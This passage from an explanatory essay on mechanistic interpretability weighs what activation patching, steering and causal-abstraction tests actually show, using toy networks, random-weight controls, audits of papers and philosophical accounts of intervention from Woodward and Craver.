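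They then edited 24 randomly chosen heads, one at a time. Five were as effective as the full edit, and none of the five had an accurate probe. A sample of 24 is too small for a precise estimate, but if it is representative, about 200 of the model's heads would work equally well, and it would make little sense to say that truthfulness is located in each of those 200.

These single-head edits are less local than they sound. In Wang and Veitch's formula, the edit is applied only through the chosen head, but its strength depends on a learned combination of the outputs of every head in that layer. The edit could therefore depend on information from the layer's 31 other heads.

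A trained edit also differs from an ordinary patch because training can build a new route from almost any location to the desired output, whereas a patch can only insert what the model computed on another input. The result is most relevant to steering and to patches along trained directions. For ordinary patching, the useful part is the control, which patches random components of the same type and size to check whether they work as well. Wang and Veitch see no useful sense in which a behaviour is located somewhere if a random alternative does just as well. But they found that the 16 probe-selected heads were slightly better at changing the model's scores on fixed multiple-choice answers, so those heads may have some special role that doesn't show in what the model writes.

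### Several circuits in one network

In a small enough network, researchers can list every possible explanation and count how many pass. Maxime Méloux and colleagues did this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*. One of their networks had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Several algorithms can compute XOR. One checks that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Another checks whether only the first input is 1 and whether only the second is, then returns 1 if either is true.

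Interpretability researchers use two strategies, and one study tried both. The first is to find a circuit and then interpret it. Many different circuits reproduced the network's answers perfectly, and a single circuit could have several interpretations consistent with its activations. The second is to propose an algorithm and then use patching to look for neurons that match its variables. The study tested two algorithms for XOR. Both matched the network perfectly, and each matched more than one set of neurons.

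These explanations conflict about which steps the network takes or where it takes them, yet they passed the tests that the field normally uses. XOR has only four possible inputs, so an incorrect explanation has few chances to fail. Real tasks have many more inputs, but real models also have far more candidate circuits.

*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that a task can have several faithful circuits with little overlap, because different sets of contributions can add up to nearly the same total. For example, if four components add 3, 1, 2 and 2 to the score of the right answer, the first pair and the last pair share no components, but each pair adds 4 in total. A small difference between the totals doesn't change the model's answer if that answer leads by a clear margin.

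Studies of language models have also found multiple circuits, but their results differ on whether those circuits are interchangeable. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) varied the inputs for a fixed task in Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters and found circuits that differed in structure but were functionally interchangeable. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied defensible choices in the analysis and found circuits that were not interchangeable. If circuits are interchangeable, researchers can still identify what the model computes without settling exactly which connections it uses. Otherwise, choosing one circuit means choosing between different accounts of the computation.

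*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reports that alternative circuits are common when a model's confidence in its answer is low and less common when it is high.

The level of detail at which a circuit is described also affects the result. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) compared circuits across inputs and tasks. Circuits made of whole components were similar across inputs, but also across unrelated tasks, because they contained largely the same MLPs. Circuits made of individual neurons were specific to a task but varied between inputs. Neither pattern fits the claim "this is the circuit for the task" well, because the claim suggests that the circuit both works across the task's inputs and is particular to the task.

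### Controls with random weights

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found brain regions that appeared to respond to the people's emotions. The analysis had tested a huge number of locations without correcting for chance findings. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies the lesson to networks, where researchers can check whether a method finds an explanation in a system that has learned nothing:

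1. Apply the method to the trained network and record a score, such as a circuit's faithfulness.
2. Make B copies of the network with random weights.
3. Apply the whole method to each copy, including any search or training, and record the score.
4. Count the copies that score at least as well as the trained network.

The p-value is then:

p = (1 + number of such copies) / (B + 1)

With 20 copies, the smallest possible value is 1/21, or about 0.048. With 100 copies, it is about 0.01.

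Its experiments tested probes rather than patches. Probes at every layer of the language model BERT predicted whether a film review was positive much better than guessing, but the test could not distinguish them at any layer from probes on 100 randomised copies of the model. For parts of speech, such as noun or verb, only probes at the middle layers beat those on the random copies. The other layers may still contain the information, because a word often reveals its own part of speech, and that information can survive a pass through random layers.

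The test is difficult to apply to patching because a model with random weights has not learned to predict "Mary" over "John". The gap between the clean and counterfactual runs may therefore be close to zero, which would make recovery meaningless. Researchers could instead compare raw changes in the output or randomise only one block of the network, a variation the paper also suggests. The control is most useful when a method trains something, because training can find an effect almost anywhere. Sutter and colleagues' flexible translations and Makelov and colleagues' search for directions in an MLP both succeeded with random weights.

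A method that scores higher on the trained network than on random networks has found something that depends on training, but this comparison isn't enough to decide between explanations of the trained network. In the example with A and B, both single-component circuits reproduce the output perfectly, so both would score at least as well as a circuit from any random copy.

### What papers disclose

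Joshi and colleagues checked how often papers use stronger language than their evidence supports. Claude Opus 4.5 classified 186 claims from 50 papers by the rung of the method and the rung of the wording. Claude put words such as "encodes" and "the circuit" on the counterfactual rung. Of the 185 claims with a valid score, 99 (53.5%) had wording on a higher rung than the method. Excluding cases that depended only on conventional phrases lowered the share to 47%. Seven language models that classified the same claims agreed only moderately.

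The coding was strict because it treated "may encode" as "encodes". Most of the mismatches were between the intervention and counterfactual rungs of the causal ladder, a distinction that means less for networks than for patients. Calling something "the circuit" suggests that it is unique, which a patching effect doesn't establish on any rung.

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, looked at whether papers state their assumptions. They list three for activation patching:

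- **Circuit completeness:** the chosen components account for all the causal pathways.
- **Pathway exclusivity:** the patch doesn't activate dormant parallel circuits.
- **Metric sufficiency:** the outcome measure captures the property that the claim is about.

Lin and Liu deliberately selected ten well-known papers, and a single coder read them. None had a dedicated section on identification assumptions, although six discussed some of these assumptions. Five presented a score such as faithfulness as support for a causal claim without separately stating the assumptions behind the claim, and three more did so in part.

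Two people then coded 30 papers, and again neither found a dedicated section in any of them. But the coders saw only each paper's title, abstract, research area, venue and year, and an abstract would rarely mention such a section even if the paper had one. The result therefore adds very little evidence to the smaller audit.

The coders also often disagreed about whether a paper disclosed its assumptions at all. They gave the same label 57% of the time, compared with about 42% expected by chance. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.26. Lin and Liu take this as a sign that papers don't state their assumptions clearly. Unclear coding rules, or abstracts too short to judge, could also explain the disagreement.

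Researchers may have tested the assumption even if their paper has no section on it. Lin and Liu record no falsifiability test in Kevin Wang and colleagues' study of the name circuit, but Wang's team tested the circuit's completeness by removing subsets of it, and the circuit sometimes failed the test.

Lin and Liu propose that papers making causal claims say so in the abstract and name their identification strategy. They want the main text to number the assumptions and, for each one, give a test or a finding that would count against it and explain how the conclusions would change if it failed. They consider the objection that interpretability is engineering and doesn't need this, and reply that authors can avoid the requirement by not using causal language. They accept that these statements could become boilerplate, and they want reviewers to distinguish substantive assumptions and tests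 from a perfunctory checklist.

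## Competing views of what an intervention explains

Readers who accept a patching study's measurements and assumptions can still disagree about whether the result explains the model's behaviour, because they have different standards for an explanation. A patch that pushes a network outside its normal range is a good case for comparing those standards.

### A patch that flips the answer

Suppose an invented network reads three inputs, a, b and c, each either 0 or 1, and answers whether at least two of them are 1. It has one hidden activation, h:

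h = 10a + 10b

score = 0.1h + c − ReLU(h − 20)

The network outputs "yes" if the score is 2 or more. On every ordinary input, h is 0, 10 or 20, so the ReLU term is 0 and the score is a + b + c. For the input (1, 0, 1), h is 10, the score is 2 and the output is "yes".

Two patches flip this answer to "no". Setting h to 0, its value when a and b are both 0, lowers the score to 1. Setting h to 30, which no input produces, lowers it much further:

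0.1 × 30 + 1 − ReLU(30 − 20) = 3 + 1 − 10 = −6

The patch to 0 works through the network's normal route, while the patch to 30 works through a hidden pathway. A researcher who saw only the patch to 30 might conclude that raising h counts against "yes", although on ordinary inputs it counts in favour. Does the patch to 30 explain anything about the network's normal behaviour?

### Woodward's four conditions

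The philosopher James Woodward developed the most influential version of interventionism, the view that X causes Y if some suitable intervention on X would change Y. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* gives two examples of unsuitable interventions. In the first, air pressure affects both a barometer's reading and the chance of a storm. If an experimenter checks the air pressure and sets the barometer's needle to match, the needle will still predict storms without causing any. In the second, patients given a drug recover because of the placebo effect of taking it, although the drug itself does nothing.

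Woodward's conditions exclude both experiments. In plain words, an intervention on X with respect to Y must meet four requirements:

1. It sets the value of X.
2. It overrides everything else that normally determines X.
3. It affects Y only through X. (The drug trial fails here.)
4. It is independent of the other causes of Y. (The barometer experiment fails here, because the experimenter's choice depends on the air pressure.)

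None of these conditions refers to whether X affects Y, which is what the experiment is supposed to find out. Pearl's definition, by contrast, requires every other mechanism to stay intact, including any that leads from X to Y. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this becomes circular if we also use interventions to define what it means for X to cause Y.

### Checking two kinds of patch

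Whether a patch meets the conditions depends on which variable the researcher says it changes. Take the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 in the copying network that Makelov and colleagues designed, where patching changed the hidden units from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The table compares this subspace patch with an ordinary patch that replaces the whole activation at one site:

| Condition | Single-site patch, target: the activation | Subspace patch, target: position along the direction | Subspace patch, target: the unit h₁ |
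|---|---|---|---|
| Sets the target | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Overrides its other causes | Yes | Yes | No, its new value still depends partly on the recipient input |
| Affects the output only through the target | Yes | Yes | No, the whole effect runs through h₂ |
| Independent of the output's other causes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The last row assumes that the researcher runs every recipient input both with and without the patch. Patching only the difficult prompts and comparing them with unpatched easy ones would violate this assumption.

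A single-site patch can also fail if the target is a concept. When Vig and colleagues patch from "man" into "nurse", the two words also differ in occupation. Any effect of that difference on the pronoun would come through a route other than gender, like the placebo effect in the drug trial.

The conditions also clarify the dispute over the copying network, in which each side can point to a real causal fact. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes a *total* cause, which changes the effect when it changes, from a *direct* cause, which changes the effect when researchers hold all other variables fixed. In the rotated coordinates that Wu and colleagues' argument relies on, patching one axis alone changes the output, so that axis is a direct cause. But its effect and that of a second axis normally cancel out, so changing x has no total effect through the pair.

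If h is the target, setting it to 30 meets all four conditions in Woodward's definition of an intervention. The hidden pathway starts at h, so the effect runs through h. The definition doesn't require the new value to be one that normally occurs.

### Invariance

Woodward (1997), in *Explanation, Invariance, and Intervention*, ties explanation to *invariance*. A relationship is invariant if it holds under some range of interventions, though not necessarily all. For example, the stretch of a spring is proportional to the weight hanging from it until the weight is heavy enough to deform the spring. This rule explains why a light weight stretches the spring by two centimetres, even though it fails for a heavy one.

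In the three-input network, raising h by 10 raises the score by 1 as long as h stays between 0 and 20. This relationship explains the "yes" on (1, 0, 1) because it implies that the answer would have been "no" if h had been 0. An interventionist can therefore treat the flip at h = 30 as a real causal effect that shows where the relationship stops holding, without treating it as an explanation of the ordinary answer.

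This reply depends on knowing which range matters, and interventionism leaves that to the researcher. Its test for causation is also very permissive, because a unit counts as a cause if some intervention on it changes the output, even if that intervention sets the unit to a value that never occurs. Calling such a unit a cause is correct as a claim about what the network could do, but most readers of an interpretability paper would take "this unit causes the answer" to mean more.

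### Which interventions are possible

Philosophers disagree about whether a causal claim requires the intervention to be possible. This affects whether we can reject the patch to 30 because h can never be 30. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes two approaches. One lets researchers imagine any variable set to any value, without asking how that could happen. The other requires the intervention to be possible in some substantial sense.

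The moon's gravity is a difficult case for the stricter approach. It causes the tides, but perhaps nothing could change it without affecting the tides in another way. A massive object that pulled the moon out of position, for instance, would also pull on the oceans. Woodward answers that the intervention need not be physically possible, as long as we can use a well-supported theory, in this case Newton's, to work out what would happen if someone carried it out.

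The two approaches can disagree about whether a relationship is causal. In general relativity, a law relates the distribution of matter and energy to the geometry of spacetime. Describing the distribution requires referring to the geometry, so it may make no sense to change one as a separate cause of the other. The permissive approach would still count the relationship as causal, but the stricter one arguably would not.

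Setting h to 30 is possible on either approach, because a researcher can do it and calculate the result. A requirement that some ordinary input produce that value would be much stronger, and closer to positivity. Woodward's possibility requirement does rule out incoherent instructions, such as changing total cholesterol while keeping both HDL and LDL the same.

### Fat-handed interventions

An intervention is *fat-handed* if it changes other causes of the outcome along with its target, as a drug with a placebo effect does. Researchers can often remove the problem with a better experimental design, for instance by giving the comparison group a dummy pill.

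When the target of an intervention is made up of lower-level parts, even a better experimental design may not isolate the target's effect. Any treatment that changes total cholesterol has to change HDL, LDL or both, and each has its own effect on the heart. Similarly, a researcher can't change a probe's score for "plural" without changing at least one coordinate of the activation, and later layers may use that coordinate for something else.

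*Constitutive relevance, mutual manipulability, and fat-handedness* (Baumgartner and Gebharter, 2016) describes a modification Woodward proposed in 2011, which lets an intervention also reach the outcome through the lower-level parts that determine the target. A drug that raises LDL and a drug that raises HDL would then both count as legitimate interventions on total cholesterol, although the two have opposite effects on heart disease.

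The modification therefore makes the intervention legitimate, but the intervention may still not have a single effect. Interventionists handle this strictly. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, "if an intervention set X to x, Y would be y" is most naturally read as true only if *every* such intervention, in the relevant circumstances, would lead to y. David Lewis's account is more lenient because it considers only the closest possible world. Suppose Y is 3 only when X is exactly 1.5, and X is in fact 1.5. For Lewis, "if X were between 1 and 3, Y would be 3" is true, because the closest world where X is in that range is the actual one. An interventionist would call it false, because other values in that range don't make Y 3.

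By the interventionist standard, the claim that removing the plural would make the model predict "is" is false if any permitted way of removing the plural gives a different result. So testing one donor sentence can refute the claim but can't establish it.

### Mutual manipulability

Fat-handedness is a particular problem for explanations of how a system's parts produce its behaviour. In *Explaining the Brain* (2007), the philosopher Carl Craver proposed a test, which he called *mutual manipulability*, for which parts belong in such an explanation. A part's activity is relevant if intervening on the part changes the behaviour of the whole and intervening on the behaviour of the whole changes the part.

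Neuroscientists test whether part of the brain affects behaviour by damaging or stimulating it and observing what the person or animal does. They test whether a task affects that part by giving someone the task and recording the part's activity. Interpretability researchers do much the same when they patch an attention head and measure the model's output, or give the model a task and record the head's activity.

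Baumgartner and Gebharter argue that the second half of the test is impossible to satisfy. Their example is the Mimosa, a plant that folds its leaves when touched. The leaves move because certain cells release potassium ions, lose pressure and collapse. The argument can be set out in five steps:

1. The leaves cannot fold without some change in these cells.
2. Anything that makes the leaves fold therefore changes the cells too.
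3. The folding does not cause the changes in the cells, because those changes are part of the folding.
4. A touch must therefore reach the cells by a route that doesn't go through the folding, which breaks Woodward's third condition.
5. The same is true of anything else that makes the leaves fold, so nobody can intervene on the folding with respect to the cells.

No part can ever pass the test of mutual manipulability, so if passing is necessary for relevance, and not only sufficient, no part is ever relevant to the whole. Under Woodward's modified conditions, the touch would count as an intervention, but it would also follow that the folding and the cells cause each other.

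Baumgartner and Gebharter suggest a repair: require that it be possible to change a cause strictly before its effect changes, so that parts and wholes that change together are not causes of each other. They then use fat-handedness as evidence that one thing is part of another. If researchers repeatedly fail to find something that folds the leaves without affecting the cells, the best explanation is that the cells' activity is part of the folding. *Why there isn't inter-level causation in mechanisms* (2015) also uses fat-handed interventions to explain how parts and wholes are related without either causing the other.

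### Matching the normal activity

Craver and two co-authors responded with a revised test. Craver, Glennan and Povich, in *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited* (2021), argue that experimenters never needed to intervene on the whole. When they tap a roundworm's head and it backs away, they intervene on the *input* to a process that ends with the worm moving. A neuron is part of the mechanism if it lies causally between the two. These results are together sufficient to show this:

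- Tapping the head while the neuron is inhibited prevents or alters the movement.
- Stimulating the neuron produces the movement.
- The neuron is active when tapping the head produces the movement.
- The activity in the first two experiments *matches* the activity in the third, meaning that it is of the same kind and the ranges of values overlap.

The matching condition applies directly to off-distribution patches. Brushing the worm's head with a hair makes a certain neuron fire faster, and extreme stimulation can kill the neuron. These two facts don't show that the neuron's death is part of the response to touch, because brushing the head never makes the neuron fire fast enough to kill it. Stimulation can also produce a different kind of activity, for example if the neuron normally fires in bursts and an experimenter stimulates it continuously.

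The activation h passes this test if we leave out the patch to 30. Setting h to 0 changes the answer on (1, 0, 1) from "yes" to "no", setting it to 20 changes the answer on (0, 0, 0) from "no" to "yes", and both values occur in ordinary runs. Setting h to 30 fails the matching condition. On this account, the flip at 30, like the neuron's death, is a real effect of an activity that never occurs in the normal process. This account rules out the patch to 30 more directly than the other views do.

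The condition still misses some unnatural states because it checks one part at a time. For example, in the network that read English and French sentences, patching feature A alone gave A an ordinary value that didn't fit the value of B. Craver and colleagues also admit they have no general definition of "the same kind" or of how much the ranges must overlap.

A part can fail the test and still be relevant. A bicycle won't work without its bottom bracket, which holds the axle between the pedals, but stimulating the bracket won't drive the bicycle forward. Losing one kidney can have no obvious effect because the other, if healthy, compensates. Language models can have similar parts, such as a component whose output is the same on every input, or backup heads.

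*Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation* (Baumgartner and Casini, 2025) objects that this leaves researchers with no way to exclude parts from the mechanism, which was one of the original aims. It also argues that tapping the worm's head doesn't change the phenomenon, which is the relationship between tap and movement. Changing that relationship would mean, for example, rewiring the worm's brain. *Rethinking interlevel experiments* (Şerban, 2026) similarly concludes that the revision reduces the relation between a mechanism and its parts to causal mediation.

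These objections matter if explanations by parts are supposed to differ from causal explanations. They matter less for patching, which researchers already treat as a form of mediation analysis. The inability to rule out parts is a more practical problem, because many papers present a circuit as containing everything that matters and nothing else.

### Causal abstraction

Researchers using *causal abstraction* judge a whole algorithm by whether it predicts the effects of interventions on components, rather than judging each component by those effects, as in the views above. Geiger, Harding and Icard treat causal abstraction's explanations as causal in Woodward's sense because such explanations identify what makes a difference to the output, show what would happen if things were different, and help people control the system.

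An algorithm explains a network, on this view, if two procedures give the same result:

- Intervene on the network, let it finish, and translate its state into the algorithm's variables.
- Translate the intervention into the algorithm's terms, carry it out there, and let the algorithm finish.

Geiger and colleagues write τ for the translation of states and ω for the translation of interventions. If i is an intervention on the network, the requirement is:

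τ(network after i) = algorithm after ω(i)

Take an algorithm for the three-input task that first computes S = a + b, then T = S + c, and answers "yes" if T is 2 or more. The translation is S = h/10 and T = score. Here is what happens on the input (1, 0, 1):

| Set h to | Occurs normally? | Network's score | Set S to | Algorithm's T | Match? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Yes | 1 | 0 | 1 | Yes |
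| 20 | Yes | 3 | 2 | 3 | Yes |
| 15 | No | 2.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 | Yes |
| 30 | No | −6 | 3 | 4 | No |

The algorithm correctly predicts the effect of one unnatural value but is badly wrong about the effect of another. So an off-distribution intervention can still fit the explanation.

### Which interventions an algorithm must predict

Changing only the inputs would not be enough to test the algorithm, because a rival that first computes R = b + c and then T = a + R also gives the right answer on all eight inputs. Interchange interventions (patches from another input) can distinguish them. Patching h from (0, 0, 1) into (1, 0, 1) gives a score of 1 and the answer "no". This matches the first algorithm, in which S becomes 0. If h carried R instead, the answer would still be "yes", because b + c is 1 for both inputs and the patch would change nothing.

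A claim about a network's intermediate steps has to cover interchange interventions. Eight recipients and eight donors give 64 pairs, and the algorithm that computes S is right for all of them. That is enough to support a claim about how the network processes its ordinary inputs. A claim that the algorithm describes the network under any value of h would be false, because the algorithm fails when h is 30.

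When an algorithm has several intermediate variables, interchange interventions can take each value from a different donor and so combine values that never occur together. A researcher who leaves out these combinations can't tell whether the network uses the variables separately, but one who includes them may reject an algorithm that is right about every ordinary input. In the network with two language features, the algorithm "output A" is right about every ordinary sentence, but one of the possible mechanisms adds 4 when the features disagree.

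For a supporter of causal abstraction, the flip at 30 explains nothing by itself. It is evidence against the algorithm if the claim covers that value and irrelevant otherwise. This answer is precise, but the mathematics doesn't determine which interventions a claim should cover, so a researcher could see the result at 30 and then narrow the claim to exclude it. Stating the set of interventions before the experiment prevents this, just as limiting the permitted translations prevents researchers from matching any network to any algorithm they choose.

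### Explanation for a purpose

Some researchers would choose the set of interventions based on what they need the explanation for. Joshi and colleagues describe a recent shift towards *pragmatic interpretability*, which measures progress on practical tasks instead of trying to understand a model's internals for its own sake. They trace this shift to older philosophical ideas and to earlier work that judged explanations by how people used them.

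From this point of view, the patch to 30 could be very useful. An engineer who plans to steer the network by increasing h needs to know that a large increase reverses the effect, and so does someone who wants to protect the network from an attacker with access to its activations. The patch doesn't help a user who only wants to predict the network's answers to ordinary inputs.

This explains why two sensible people could value the same experiment differently, but usefulness doesn't settle what the experiment shows about the mechanism. The hidden pathway produces the flip regardless of anyone's purpose. Joshi and colleagues make the related objection that success on one practical measure gives no reason to expect success elsewhere unless researchers know why the method worked. An engineer who tested increases only up to h = 20 would find that steering worked perfectly, and would have no warning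 of what happens at h = 30.

Joshi and colleagues also accept that what people can learn about a system depends on how they can interact with it. They give the example of two iron filings, one magnetised and one not, which look and weigh the same but respond differently to a magnet. An off-distribution patch can similarly reveal a pathway that ordinary inputs never would. Whether that pathway explains the model's behaviour on ordinary inputs is a separate question.

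### Evidence from several methods

A pluralist would not rely on one patch for the whole explanation. Craver and colleagues mention correlations, the order of events and physical structure as other evidence about mechanisms. For instance, two cells that have no connection can't signal to each other directly. Similarly, interpretability researchers can use a model's weights to show that a later component doesn't read a particular direction.

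In *Representation in large language models*, Yetman (2025) proposes that an internal state represents a feature if the state carries information about the feature, the model can use that information, using it makes the relevant behaviour robust, and the state plays a causal role in the behaviour. Probes test the first two conditions, and interventions test the last two.

Yetman's main example is Othello-GPT, a small model trained on move sequences from the board game Othello. A linear probe could read from its activations whether each square was empty or held by the current player or the opponent. Researchers then added a vector that changed one piece from "yours" to "mine", and the model's predicted moves changed to fit the altered board. Some altered boards might never arise in a legal game. If the model still predicts suitable moves for them, memorising which moves follow which would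 not easily explain its success. Here, taking the model outside its normal range can strengthen an explanation, because the account of the normal mechanism correctly predicted an unusual result.

The flip at 30 has no such support. Recording h on all eight inputs shows that it never exceeds 20, and reading the formula shows that the ReLU term is inactive in that range, so the flip came from a route the network doesn't normally use. The pluralist's best answer is therefore that a patch contributes to an explanation only when other evidence connects it to normal behaviour.

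Adding methods helps less if they share a source of error. In the method that Wang and Veitch tested, accurate probes and successful edits relied on the same activations, so they were not independent reasons to think that certain heads were special.

### The comparison with brain stimulation

Yetman also defends patching by comparing it with methods in other sciences. Interventions on language models are hard to interpret when causes overlap or when several causes could each produce the effect alone. But every application of interventionism faces such causes, and Yetman argues that interpretability therefore has no special difficulty in principle. One of Yetman's comparisons is with *transcranial magnetic stimulation*, in which a magnetic coil held near the head induces electric currents in the brain. Neuroscientists still debate how to interpret its effects.

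Researchers who study networks are clearly better placed to untangle redundant causes than those who study brains. Yetman imagines a house that burns down after a grease fire and a lightning strike at the same moment. With a time machine, we could prevent one of them and see whether the house still burned. Researchers can do this with a network by changing one component and rerunning it on the same input, although testing every combination of components soon becomes impractical. Geiger and colleagues point out that researchers can also measure and change a network's activations with perfect precision. In a brain, by contrast, a magnetic pulse affects many neurons at once, and the brain is never in exactly the same state twice.

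The problem of unnatural states depends on the kind of intervention. An activation copied from an ordinary run is at least a value the site normally takes, while a magnetic pulse may make neurons fire in a pattern that never otherwise occurs. Steering is closer to the pulse. Yetman describes an experiment in which researchers set a Golden Gate Bridge feature in the language model Claude 3 Sonnet to ten times its original value, and the model began to identify itself as the bridge. This shows the feature can affect what the model writes about, but it is weak evidence about what the feature does at ordinary strength.

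An effect from a trained intervention can be weaker evidence than an effect from brain stimulation. Gradient descent can adjust a direction over thousands of runs until the direction changes the output, as Makelov and colleagues' search did even with random weights. Neuroscientists cannot search a living brain that thoroughly, so an effect of stimulation is less likely to result from a search for effects.

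Comparing patching to brain stimulation is a good reply to someone who trusts stimulation but rejects patching on principle. The comparison can't show that a particular patch is informative, because unnatural stimulation can mislead neuroscientists too. They can check for this by recording the same neurons during an ordinary task and comparing that activity with what the stimulation produced. This check is much easier on a language model, because the researcher can record activations at the site on thousands of ordinary inputs before choosing what to patch in.
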